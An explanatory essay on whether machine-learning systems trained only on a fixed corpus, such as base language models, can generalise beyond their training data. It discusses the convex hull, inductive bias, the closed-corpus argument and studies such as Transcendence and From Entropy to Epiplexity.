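# Can machine-learning systems that never interact with the world generalise beyond their training data?

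## What counts as learning without interaction, and as going beyond the training distribution?

Generalisation means giving correct answers on cases that a system did not meet during training. Most of the theory concerns a mild form of it, in which the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It is harder to say whether a system can also handle cases from other sources, especially if it was trained only on text. A large language model learns from a corpus, a fixed body of text written by other people, and carried out none of the experiments described there. Some researchers conclude that such a system can represent only a closed picture of the world and must fail outside it (the closed-corpus argument), while others point to models that solve new problems. The two sides often argue about different questions, because "beyond the training data" has at least four meanings and interaction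 with the world can enter at three points in a system's life cycle.

### How a model learns from a corpus

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The function takes a run of tokens and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this one comes next. Suppose that the corpus contains the sentence "The kettle began to boil", and that after the first four words the model puts a probability of 0.2 on "boil". The training program charges a penalty of −ln 0.2, about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 the penalty would have been about 0.1. Gradient descent, the standard optimisation procedure, then works out how each weight would have to move to make the penalty smaller, shifts all the weights a little that way, and goes on to the next stretch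 of text. Over a corpus of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, training looks for weights that minimise the average penalty:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict the next word in a corpus. It is a passive learner because its outputs never affect the data it receives. For example, if the next word in the corpus is "boil", it stays "boil" whatever the model predicts. If nobody wrote down what happens when a kettle runs dry, the model has no way to find out during training.

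On the textbook account, this procedure estimates a probability distribution over strings of text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as such a distribution and adds that the true distribution for any natural language is unknown. Researchers therefore cannot compare their estimate with it, and *Transparency at the Source* (2023) explains that the best they can do is score the model on new text from the same unknown source. In that study, the researchers instead derived a huge artificial grammar from real parsed sentences and trained models on a corpus generated from it, so they could check the models against a known distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper, states the usual assumption that training documents are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but acknowledges that real distributions change over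 time and that real corpora contain duplicates.

The assumption matters because it justifies expecting a system with a good test score to do well in actual use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a contract under which training and test examples come from the same distribution. Write P for the distribution behind the training data, Q for the one that the system meets in use, and R for average error. Then R(Q) = R(P) + [R(Q) − R(P)]. This identity is trivial, and useful only because it isolates the bracketed term. More data from P improve the estimate of R(P) but provide no information about how Q differs from P. Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that people are responsible for predicting that the place of deployment will resemble the training and test data, and that the model's test score cannot justify this prediction.

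### Is there a distribution to go beyond?

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, reject this picture. They argue that data about people have no true distribution, and that researchers should not assume one even as an idealisation. Suppose a bank wants to predict default. Among millions of records, three people share one profile, with a very high income and everything else in their favour, and two of the three happened to default. If the true distribution is just the set of frequencies in the population, then the true probability of default for that profile is two thirds, which no sensible bank would want to learn.

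The choice of population also changes the answer. Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict income in the four largest US states, one model in each pair on 2017 data and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. The two models in each pair did about equally well on 2018 data, but when they were carefully tuned, around a tenth of their individual predictions differed by at least 10%.

They instead use a finite pool of actual cases, taking l + k of them and picking l for training, without replacement. They consider a class of models with limited flexibility (a finite "VC dimension" h), with k at least as large as l and l above 2/ε. They show that the share of possible picks in which the error on the remaining cases differs from the training error by more than ε is below 9 · (2l)^h / h! · exp(−ε²l/4). As l grows, the exponential term shrinks faster than (2l)^h grows, so with a large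 sample the two errors are within ε of each other for nearly every pick.

This leaves most of learning theory intact, as Höltgen and Williamson say, and they accept distributions as a useful fiction for stable devices such as roulette wheels. But it does mean that one cannot speak of "the" training distribution without naming a population. Their warning seems to apply to a web corpus, which consists largely of what people chose to write. Researchers who test language models have met the same problem in practice. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that "out-of-distribution" is less clear-cut for language than in other settings, partly because a natural distribution of language is hard to define. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a toy case for this reason. The experiment trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a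 corpus of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors, and then feeds it stories with typos. This makes it possible to state exactly what was new to the model, which is usually impossible for a model trained on much of the web.

### Four meanings of "beyond"

In the weakest sense, a model goes beyond its training data when it handles cases outside the sample, meaning cases that were not in the training set but came from the same source. For example, a model trained on 50,000 photographs classifies one more from that source. Machine-learning models do this routinely, which is compatible with the closed-corpus argument.

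Going beyond the training data can be defined geometrically as falling outside the convex hull of the sample, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a flat sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Many writers use "interpolation" only for cases inside the hull and "extrapolation" only for cases outside it.

Test cases can also fall outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of cases to which it gives non-zero probability. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) separates this from shifts in which the same cases appear in different proportions. In those shifts, if no case is more than κ times as likely in the test as in training, average error can grow at most κ-fold, because the test error is the training error with new weights, none above κ. Outside the support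 no such κ exists, and the error can be anything. A new combination of familiar features is one way to fall outside the support, as when training covered every colour and every shape but never a green triangle.

In the last sense of going beyond the training distribution, the inputs look familiar but the rule that determines the right answers has changed. If a parliament raises a tax, the question of what a person on a given income owes reads the same as before but has a different answer. New facts, such as a change of prime minister, have the same effect. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that the rule stays fixed, so their guarantees don't apply here. A system can't infer the new tax rate from its old training data unless that data contained some indication of the change or someone states the rate in the prompt.

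People arguing about language models can easily switch from one of these meanings to another. A model's success on a new combination refutes the claim that models only repeat their training data, but not the claim that they fail when the rule changes.

### Why the convex hull draws the line in the wrong place

Two-dimensional pictures of the hull are misleading in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero if N stays below 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. The chance shrinks because a point lies outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in even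 one direction, and a high-dimensional space has an enormous number of directions in which that can happen.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers a standard image-recognition network uses to represent a picture, kept a random few of them, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For ImageNet, which has a million training photographs, 90% of test images fell inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26% when they kept 20, and 1% when they kept 30. By the hull definition, such networks extrapolate on nearly every test image. They still classify test images very well, so lying outside the hull does not indicate that an image is hard to classify.

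A circle shows the problem with defining extrapolation as leaving the convex hull of the training data. If the training points lie on a circle, any new point on the circle falls outside their hull, because the straight lines between neighbours cut inside the curve. Yet the new point is well within the support of the distribution, and if the points are described by their angle, it lies between two neighbours. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the general point that in high dimensions, even ordinary generalisation within one distribution requires extrapolation in the hull sense.

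Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied to Balestriero and colleagues by examining compressed versions of networks' internal representations. The experiments used small, simple networks that classify easy datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs. An autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow bottleneck and then rebuilds them, compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. Whether a network interpolates therefore depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. Both sides agree that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to individual training examples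 was a better one.

The hull argument is still used. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) mentions it as a motive for work on prediction outside the support. Going from "outside the hull" to "outside the support" needs more care than it usually gets, because the extra point on the circle is outside the hull but inside the support.

### A line, a sine curve and the learner's built-in preference

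The edge of the support is a more serious boundary. Suppose an instrument records y at a hundred values of x between −0.2 and 0.2, with errors of about 0.01, and we want to know whether y = x or y = sin x. Since sin x = x − x³/6 + …, the two differ by about 0.0013 at x = 0.2, which is far below the error of a single reading and too small for a hundred readings to reveal. At x = 3.14, however, the line gives 3.14 and the sine gives roughly zero. The learner will return some value there even though the data are not enough to distinguish the two hypotheses. A better instrument would rule out the line, but the difficulty would remain, because a curve can match the sine perfectly from −0.2 to 0.2 and take any values outside that range.

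The learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, determines the value at 3.14. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, demonstrated this bias in neural networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on simple functions over the interval from −5 to 5, leaving a gap in the middle, and examined the networks' output outside that interval. The result depended on the activation function, the small non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the output continued as a straight line. With tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off, it settled to a constant. Neither continued a sine wave, although the training interval spanned more than one and a half periods. With x + sin²x as the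 activation function, the network did continue the wave, at the right frequency but a slightly wrong height.

According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), ReLU networks become linear almost immediately outside the training range, so they extrapolate linear functions well but sine functions badly. Ziyin and colleagues fixed the problem with sine functions by building periodicity into the network rather than relying on the data to supply it.

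More general biases can also make extrapolation possible. Netanyahu and colleagues describe a new input as a training input x′ plus a difference Δ, chosen so that x′ and Δ have each occurred in training, though never together. This turns a problem outside the support into a problem of new combinations. The identity sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ shows how this can succeed for the sine. A learner that has the factors for familiar x′ and familiar Δ can combine them to compute the sine of an input outside the support. Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the test error when the target breaks down into a limited number of such products and the training data cover enough of the pairs. Under these assumptions about the world, a passive learner can provably generalise outside the support of its training data.

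The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner needs a bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reports a version in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-class classification problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with the example of predicting whether the oatmeal will be tasty on three successive mornings. There are eight possible histories, and every prediction method is right each time in one of them, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three and wrong each time in one.

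The theorem does not prove that machines cannot generalise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving all eight histories equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because each morning is then an independent coin toss. Real data have more structure, which Goldblum and colleagues measure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Real datasets compress well, unlike almost all the datasets in the theorem's average, and language models favour simple sequences even before training. The theorem is not specific to passive learners either. If the labels were independent coin tosses, choosing which case to examine next would help no more than reading a list of cases that someone else had chosen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the theorem to show that a learner working from data alone must have some inductive bias. Experiments are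 needed to find out whether a particular bias suits the world.

### Where interaction can enter

Interaction means acting on something outside the model and receiving the result. In interactive data collection, the learner's actions affect what the data contain, as when a robot pushes a cup and films what happens. In interactive training, the system makes attempts, something outside it responds, and the weights change based on the response. The main example is reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a system's attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When a system interacts during use, its weights stay fixed, but it uses the result of each action to choose what to do next.

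Four kinds of system fall in different places. The table describes typical cases, and individual products vary.

| System | Data collection | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None of its own; other people wrote the text | None | None, if it only continues a prompt |
| Chatbot after RL | None for the original corpus | Yes: people or automatic judges score its answers | Through the user's replies, and more if it has tools |
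| Coding agent (a language model that can run programs) | None for the original corpus | Usually: it practises on tasks with automatic tests | Yes: it runs code and reads the errors |
| Weather model that learns from archives | None of its own; instruments and physical simulations supplied the archive | None | None: it receives new observations, but its forecasts do not move the weather |

A base model's corpus contains many records of other people's interaction with the world, such as laboratory reports, recipes and accounts of how somebody fixed a bug. The model learns from the results of those experiments but did not choose which ones to run. Training a chatbot with reinforcement learning also involves interaction, but the feedback may be only one score per answer, and a judge who scores an answer without testing it in the world can reward one that merely reads well.

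The weather model shows that a system can receive new data without interacting with the world, though discussions often conflate the two. Before each forecast it receives fresh measurements that were not in its archive, but it does nothing to the atmosphere. A coding agent both receives new data and interacts. When it solves an unfamiliar problem after six failed test runs, the corpus, the earlier practice and the six error messages may all have helped, and the success alone does not show how much each contributed.

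## Why might a fixed corpus be a closed picture of the world?

The closed-corpus argument is about base models, which learn from a corpus and never act on the world. Several writers have contributed parts of it, and put together it runs like this:

1. A corpus is a finite record that other people made for their own purposes. It leaves out whatever they did not notice or did not bother to write down, and it contains their mistakes.
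2. Training rewards a model for agreeing with that record. Where the corpus repeats a falsehood, predicting the falsehood earns a smaller penalty than predicting the truth.
3. The model cannot compare a sentence with the thing it describes, so nothing in training shows it where the record is wrong or silent.
4. The model can therefore be right only where the record is right.

Step 4 does not follow, because a model can be right by luck or because its inductive bias happens to suit the world, as when a network with a periodic activation function continued a sine wave past its training data. The argument does support a slightly weaker conclusion, that a passive learner has no reliable way to answer questions its corpus leaves open. Suppose two possible worlds would have produced exactly the same corpus but differ in the answer to some question. Apart from random variation in training, the model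 would be the same in both worlds and give the same answer, so it would be wrong in at least one of them. Even if it divided its probability between the answers, it could not give more than half to the right one in both worlds.

It is hard to dispute that a fixed corpus cannot distinguish between two worlds that would both have produced it. The same limit applies to anyone with finite evidence, including a physicist, although a physicist can choose an experiment whose result would differ between the two worlds. The argument also doesn't show how much a corpus leaves open. A corpus can contain enough evidence to answer a question even if none of its sentences states the answer, and most of the disagreement is about how often this happens.

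### An octopus on a telegraph cable

The best-known version of the argument is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands and knows no English taps the cable. It is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

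Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks B to try it. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so at best it can send the sort of praise that B sent for earlier inventions. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

The octopus has never encountered the things that the words refer to, and it has also read very little, since the islanders never discussed bears or weapons. Bender and Koller's main claim concerns the first limitation. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and they argue that a learner that receives only the forms cannot recover this relation. A system could fail to recover it and still give excellent advice about bears. The test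 of generalisation is whether the advice works, and an octopus that had intercepted far more conversations would have come across a good deal of advice about bears.

Bender and Koller's other example is easier to test. They imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without any sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it what a given program prints. Such a corpus shows how programs are written but not what they do. A web corpus, however, also contains tutorials and bug reports that show programs next to their output, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that links text to something outside it.

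### Fixed data in a changing world

A larger corpus would teach the octopus much of what it doesn't know, but it would still contain nothing from after the day its collection stopped. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that every finite, offline dataset is incomplete, because there are infinitely many facts about the world, and stationary, because it does not change when the world does. Their example is a virtual assistant that answers questions and orders taxis. If its developers trained it only once, on a fixed set of conversations, it would soon be out of date on products, events and even the way people talk.

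Jiang and colleagues extend the point to learners that do interact. They call a simulator static if the list of things that can vary in it stays the same throughout training. The computer game NetHack is an example. Its layout can change from game to game, but an agent could play it forever without meeting anything outside the range its designers allowed for. Interaction alone is therefore not enough, so they recommend adding an outer loop to training that keeps looking for informative data beyond the current dataset or simulator.

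It doesn't follow that the model itself has to act. They leave open whether the system or its designers choose the new data, and engineers could keep the assistant reasonably up to date by retraining it every week on well-chosen conversations. Learners that act also have incomplete data, since no robot will ever observe infinitely many facts.

Landgrebe and Smith (2021) go further in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, denying that any amount of recorded data could be enough. They contrast engineered systems such as steam engines, which have a fixed set of variables, with complex systems such as the weather, animals and people. In a complex system, new variables can appear, as when a child learns to swim, and the parts behave differently in different surroundings. They also call complex systems non-ergodic, meaning that no length of observation reveals stable laws.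 Their example is a group of children in a playground, whose patterns of play can change at any time for any number of reasons. Samples from such a process never represent it, so a model fitted to them will eventually fail.

A year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Landgrebe and Smith concluded that machines could not learn to hold real conversations from recordings of conversations. Language models now converse fluently and at length, most of them after some reinforcement learning, so the argument must rule out too much. Its last step seems weak, because a sample can support good predictions about part of a process without representing all of it. Landgrebe and Smith mention regular patterns in complex systems, such as heartbeats and sleep cycles. They cite weather forecasts as a failure because these lose accuracy over longer periods, but a forecast for tomorrow is usually good.

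Their argument would also rule out much learning by interaction, since they claim that nobody could supply a suitable series of rewards for training an agent in a complex environment. But the point about new variables still holds, because if people start doing something that nobody has done before, no existing corpus describes it.

### Inherited mistakes

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, worry about errors in the record as well as gaps. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they imagine training a system on human reasoning from earlier periods. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits if its corpus came from 5,000 years ago, God if it came from 1,000 years ago, and Newtonian mechanics if it came from 300 years ago. People moved beyond each of these explanations by forming hypotheses, running experiments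 and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that without such contact with the world, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Reinforcement learning does not remove the problem if people supply the scores. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, the system cannot discover that a recipe the expert underrates makes a better cake. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. For example, someone who has eaten the cake could report how it tasted.

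Silver and Sutton's historical example shows that somebody had to make new observations, but not that the learner had to. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses largely from Tycho Brahe's observations, and neither man could experiment on the planets. A passive learner with Brahe's tables in its corpus would have had much the same evidence as Kepler. Silver and Sutton's conclusion is also more cautious than the closed-corpus argument. They say that imitating humans is probably not enough on its own to produce superhuman intelligence on many important topics, which is compatible with a lot of generalisation below that level.

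Silver and Sutton have both repeated the message since. Silver told an audience in Heidelberg, as Physics World reported, that supplying existing human knowledge does not answer the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn for itself. This is a view about which problem matters most, and a model could generalise well from a corpus without solving that problem. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), an introduction to a talk by Sutton, describes a move beyond learning "solely from human data". Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. These two kinds of prediction overlap when the person is reporting what happened, since a model has to predict an experiment's result to predict the last line of the laboratory report.

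### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon*, try to turn the argument into a formal limit and to test it. On their definition, a task lies beyond a language model's Novelty Horizon if at least one of three conditions holds:

- the required output lies outside the convex hull of the training distribution's support;
- the task requires causal reasoning that goes beyond the statistical patterns the model learned from its corpus;
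- the task concerns events, theories or measurements from after the end of the training data.

The definition also states that the model cannot reliably perform any task beyond the horizon, so it assumes what the experiment ought to show. The hull condition is far too broad because nearly every new point in a high-dimensional space lies outside the hull, which would put nearly every task beyond the horizon. The condition about time, read literally, is just as broad, because even tomorrow's temperature is measured after the training data ends. Kimuya and colleagues explain that the problem arises when the future departs from past patterns, but nobody can check that in advance. The causal condition is more promising because it names a specific kind of reasoning that researchers can test.

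Kimuya and colleagues chose a short circuit containing three diodes, which conduct mainly in one direction and were used here to limit the voltage. They asked GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, to write programs that would generate realistic measurements. One prompt gave only the nominal voltages and currents, and the other gave the full experimental procedure. They then compared the programs' output with real measurements from earlier work. The table shows the results for the 2.5-volt setting. R² measures how well their formula for the circuit fits the data. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average voltage.

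| Source of the data | Mean voltage | Mean current | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real circuit | 0.913 V | 8.462 A | −0.063 |
| Model with nominal values only | 2.501 V | 50.014 A | −0.45 to −0.61 (range over both voltage settings) |
| Model with full procedure | 0.0535 V | 4.893 A | −25,967 |

The generated data were clearly wrong. With nominal values only, the mean power was 125.1 watts, about 16 times the real 7.72 watts. With the full procedure, the voltage was about 17 times too low, and the current had a kurtosis of 65.4, compared with 0.6 in the real data, so rare extreme values dominated its variation. The noise was also unrealistic, with a correlation between successive voltage readings of about 0.05 in the data from the sparse prompt, compared with 0.47 in the real circuit. Kimuya and colleagues saw similar failures when they asked the model to write out the numbers directly instead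 of writing a program.

The paper concludes that the architecture of language models is responsible, but the experiment cannot establish this. The sparse prompt did not mention the diodes, so an electrical engineer could not have arrived at 0.9 volts either. The full prompt is a fairer test, but a bad result from one model on one type of task could come from the prompt or a badly written program. Testing a familiar circuit under the same conditions would have shown whether novelty made the difference.

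One result goes against the theory. The data from the full prompt all fell in the low-voltage range where Ohm's law applies, which Kimuya and colleagues place inside the horizon. In that data, the voltage tended to fall as the current rose, which is impossible for a resistor. GPT-5.2 is also not a passive learner, since OpenAI trained it further with reinforcement learning. Kimuya and colleagues date their version to March 2024, more than a year before GPT-5 came out, so it is unclear which model they used.

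The finding that Kimuya and colleagues consider most striking proves very little. They compared each recorded resistance, R, with the recorded voltage divided by the recorded current, V/I. The typical discrepancy was 5.78 × 10⁻³ ohms in the real data and 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data. They call the smaller discrepancy physically impossible because real voltage and current readings have independent noise. But by their own account, R was calculated as V/I rather than measured separately, so the discrepancy should be zero however noisy the readings are. The discrepancy in the real data probably comes from rounding or averaging. For instance, cutting R off after two decimal places would produce a typical error of about 5.8 × 10⁻³ ohms if the discarded digits were evenly spread. Kimuya and colleagues also count the same kind of match as a sign of consistency when it appears in the real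 data, where power equals V times I to machine precision.

Their formula does not describe the real circuit well either. They expected an R² above 0.95 on the real data but got −0.063 and −0.027 at the two voltage settings, slightly worse than a constant would do. The resistance they fitted to the real data also sat at the lowest value they allowed, which they treat as a sign of faulty data when the data comes from the model. Their overall score for the data from the full prompt is zero in the abstract but undefined in the results.

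### What many records imply together

Like the closed-corpus argument, the opposing view starts from the fact that training rewards agreement with the record. The pseudonymous writer janus made an influential case for it in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. A base model can produce text of any length by choosing a next token, adding it to the text and predicting again. This moves the situation in the text forward in time, much as a physics program calculates the future positions of planets, which is why janus calls such models simulators. If a model has learned the rules behind many recorded sequences, it can apply them to situations that no record describes.

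Suppose a corpus consists of a thousand reports such as "a steel ball dropped from 5 metres landed after 1.01 seconds", with many different heights. No report mentions gravity, but height = ½gt², so this report implies that g = 2 × 5/1.01² ≈ 9.8 metres per second squared. A model that has learned the formula and this number can predict how long a ball takes to fall from a height that isn't in the corpus. If the model is too small to memorise every report, learning the rule also reduces its training loss more than memorising as many reports as it can.

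Text can also carry information that its author never states. janus gave GPT-4's base model the text of an online comment, followed by the words "comment by", and the model assigned a probability of about 92% to the right name, that of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. For a second commenter, it gave the right name only 6%, but this was over a thousand times the probability it gave that name after Gwern's comment. A weaker base model, whose training data ended on the same date, did much worse on both. Two comments are a very small sample, and a copy of either in the training data would invalidate the test. Still, a passive learner had picked up people's writing styles well enough to recognise them.

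How much of the world a corpus implies is a separate issue, which janus later listed among the open questions about simulators. The falling balls show one limit of inference. Air resistance hardly matters over a fall of a few metres, so a model with only these reports would badly underestimate how long a small ball takes to fall from an aeroplane.

### Three premises to test separately

The closed-corpus argument combines claims about information, causation and correction, and each could be true while the others are false.

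The information premise is that a corpus determines little beyond what its sentences state. Researchers can test this by building a corpus that implies an answer without stating it, then checking whether a passive learner finds the answer. Success would count against the premise, but failure would be harder to interpret because the learner may have missed information that was in the corpus.

The causation premise is that records of what happened do not show what would happen if somebody intervened. In a log of barometer readings and weather, a falling needle often comes before a storm, but the log does not show what would follow if someone pushed the needle down by hand. The premise may hold for the log but not for a web corpus, in which people describe their experiments. A good test would use interventions that are missing from the training data and for which continuing the observed pattern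 gives the wrong answer.

According to the correction premise, a learner without feedback from outside its corpus cannot find and repair the errors in it. Whether that is true depends on the kind of error. If careless observers misread their stopwatches in all directions, the errors largely cancel out, and a model can learn a better value of g than most individual reports imply. But if every observer used the same faulty tape measure, which made each height 2% too large, the reports would fit g = 10.0 as neatly as accurate ones fit 9.8, and the learner could not detect the fault from them. A few drops measured with a good tape would reveal it, whether the learner carried them out or somebody else added the results to the corpus.

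## Can a model extract more from a corpus than was put into it?

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, looks like a proof of the information premise. Let M be a mechanism in the world, such as the law that governs falling objects, D the corpus, and Y whatever a model produces after training on D. If the mechanism can affect the output only through the corpus, the three form a chain M → D → Y, and

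I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D).

The mutual information I(M;D) is the average number of bits by which seeing the corpus D reduces uncertainty about the mechanism M. Suppose eight mechanisms are equally likely, so identifying the right one takes 3 bits, and the corpus always narrows them down to two. Then I(M;D) is 2 bits, and no training method can produce the third bit.

The inequality therefore means that processing alone cannot produce new information about the world. If every observer used the same faulty tape measure, for example, processing their measurements cannot reveal the fault. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) states the bound with background information B added to the data: I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B). B covers knowledge that engineers build into the model, as when they choose a periodic activation function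 because they know that tides repeat.

But the inequality limits the output to what the corpus implies, which can be far more than it states. Extra computation can make this implied information usable. In a version of Zenil and colleagues' example, a coin is in one of eight boxes. The data are the contents of all eight boxes, so they determine the coin's location, which is 3 bits of information. A learner with time to open only four boxes finds the coin half the time and otherwise has four candidates left, so it gains 2 bits on average. Opening the other four raises the average to 3 bits, although the data have not changed.

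### Structure for a learner with limited computing power

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can get out of a dataset. They start from three claims that classical information theory supports and that practice seems to contradict:

- A fixed calculation cannot add information. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from little more than the rules and ended with megabytes of knowledge about how to win.
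- The order of the data makes no difference to how much information they contain. Yet a text that gives two large prime numbers and then their product is much easier to predict than one that gives the product first, because multiplying is easy and factorising is hard.
- The best possible model of some data is the process that generated them, so there is nothing to learn beyond that process. Yet a novelist who has already chosen the murderer can plant clues without solving anything, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to solve the case.

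All three claims assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues set a time limit T instead. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, and pick the one that minimises the sum of the program's length and the number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, and the number of remaining bits is the data's time-bounded entropy. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. Random digits have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since no program predicts them much better than guessing.

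Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve, which plots the prediction penalty during training. The rough estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. If the penalty falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens and then stays flat, the area is ½ × 6 × 1,000,000, or 3 million bits. With random data the curve never falls, and with very simple data it falls at once, so both give a small area. Finzi and colleagues also have a more rigorous method, which usually gives values several times smaller but tends to rank datasets in a similar order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

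One experiment trained a network on data generated by cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. The network was given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. It learned one rule almost immediately and made no progress on another, but on a third, rule 54, it kept improving as training continued. The programs that generated the three datasets were almost identical, but only rule 54 produced data with much structure for the network to learn.

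The Game of Life shows why a learner might need to know more than the rules that generated its data. Each cell in a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce recurring shapes, including "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rules a thousand times. One with less computing power does better to recognise gliders and other shapes and learn what happens when they collide. A catalogue of these shapes and collisions is much longer than the rules, and nobody put it into the program that generates the data.

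Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life fits their formal definition of emergence, and their experiment used a different cellular automaton, rule 54. With little computing power, a network that predicted the final row directly did best, and its estimated epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a certain amount of computing power, a network that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better and had a much shorter description, probably because it had found the rule itself.

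Another experiment comes closer to ordinary inference. A table gave the probability of each of eight symbols coming next, given the current one. The network was given part of the table, then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. The program that generated the sequence only looked up probabilities in the table, but the network's final loss matched that of a predictor that uses the visible entries and estimates the hidden ones from the sequence so far. The network had learned a method of inference that the generating program did not contain, without acting on anything.

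Learning such structure may not help a model outside its training distribution. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, both models were equally good at chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is only one comparison in one game. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee out-of-distribution generalisation, because epiplexity measures the amount of structure and not its relevance. It does not measure truth either, since false reports can have as much structure as accurate ones.

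### Outplaying the players in the corpus

A corpus also combines the work of many people, so a model might do better than any one of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this by training small language models to predict the next move in games from the chess site Lichess, using only games by players rated below a fixed limit. The training text gave the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. In games against the chess program Stockfish, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

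The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how the model picks its moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicted, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely one. Suppose that in every position, 60% of players find the right move and the others make a variety of mistakes. A well-trained model gives the right move a probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 1 it errs 40% of the time, as the players do, but near zero it is almost always right, because picking the most likely move amounts to taking a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that without lowering the temperature, a model that matches its data perfectly cannot beat the best player in the data, at least if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position.

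A model that plays the most likely move will find the right one even if only 30% of players chose it, as long as no single mistake was as common. But this has to hold in each position separately. If a trap leads 70% of players to make the same mistake, the model will make it too, and more reliably than they did.

Results from real games were much less clear-cut than this example. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from about 23% to 30%, and the average chance of winning by about two percentage points. Most of the gain came from a few positions, as one would expect if weak players usually lose through occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because the players in its training data varied less in their moves. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the difference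 between 1500 and 2000 players is not just random errors.

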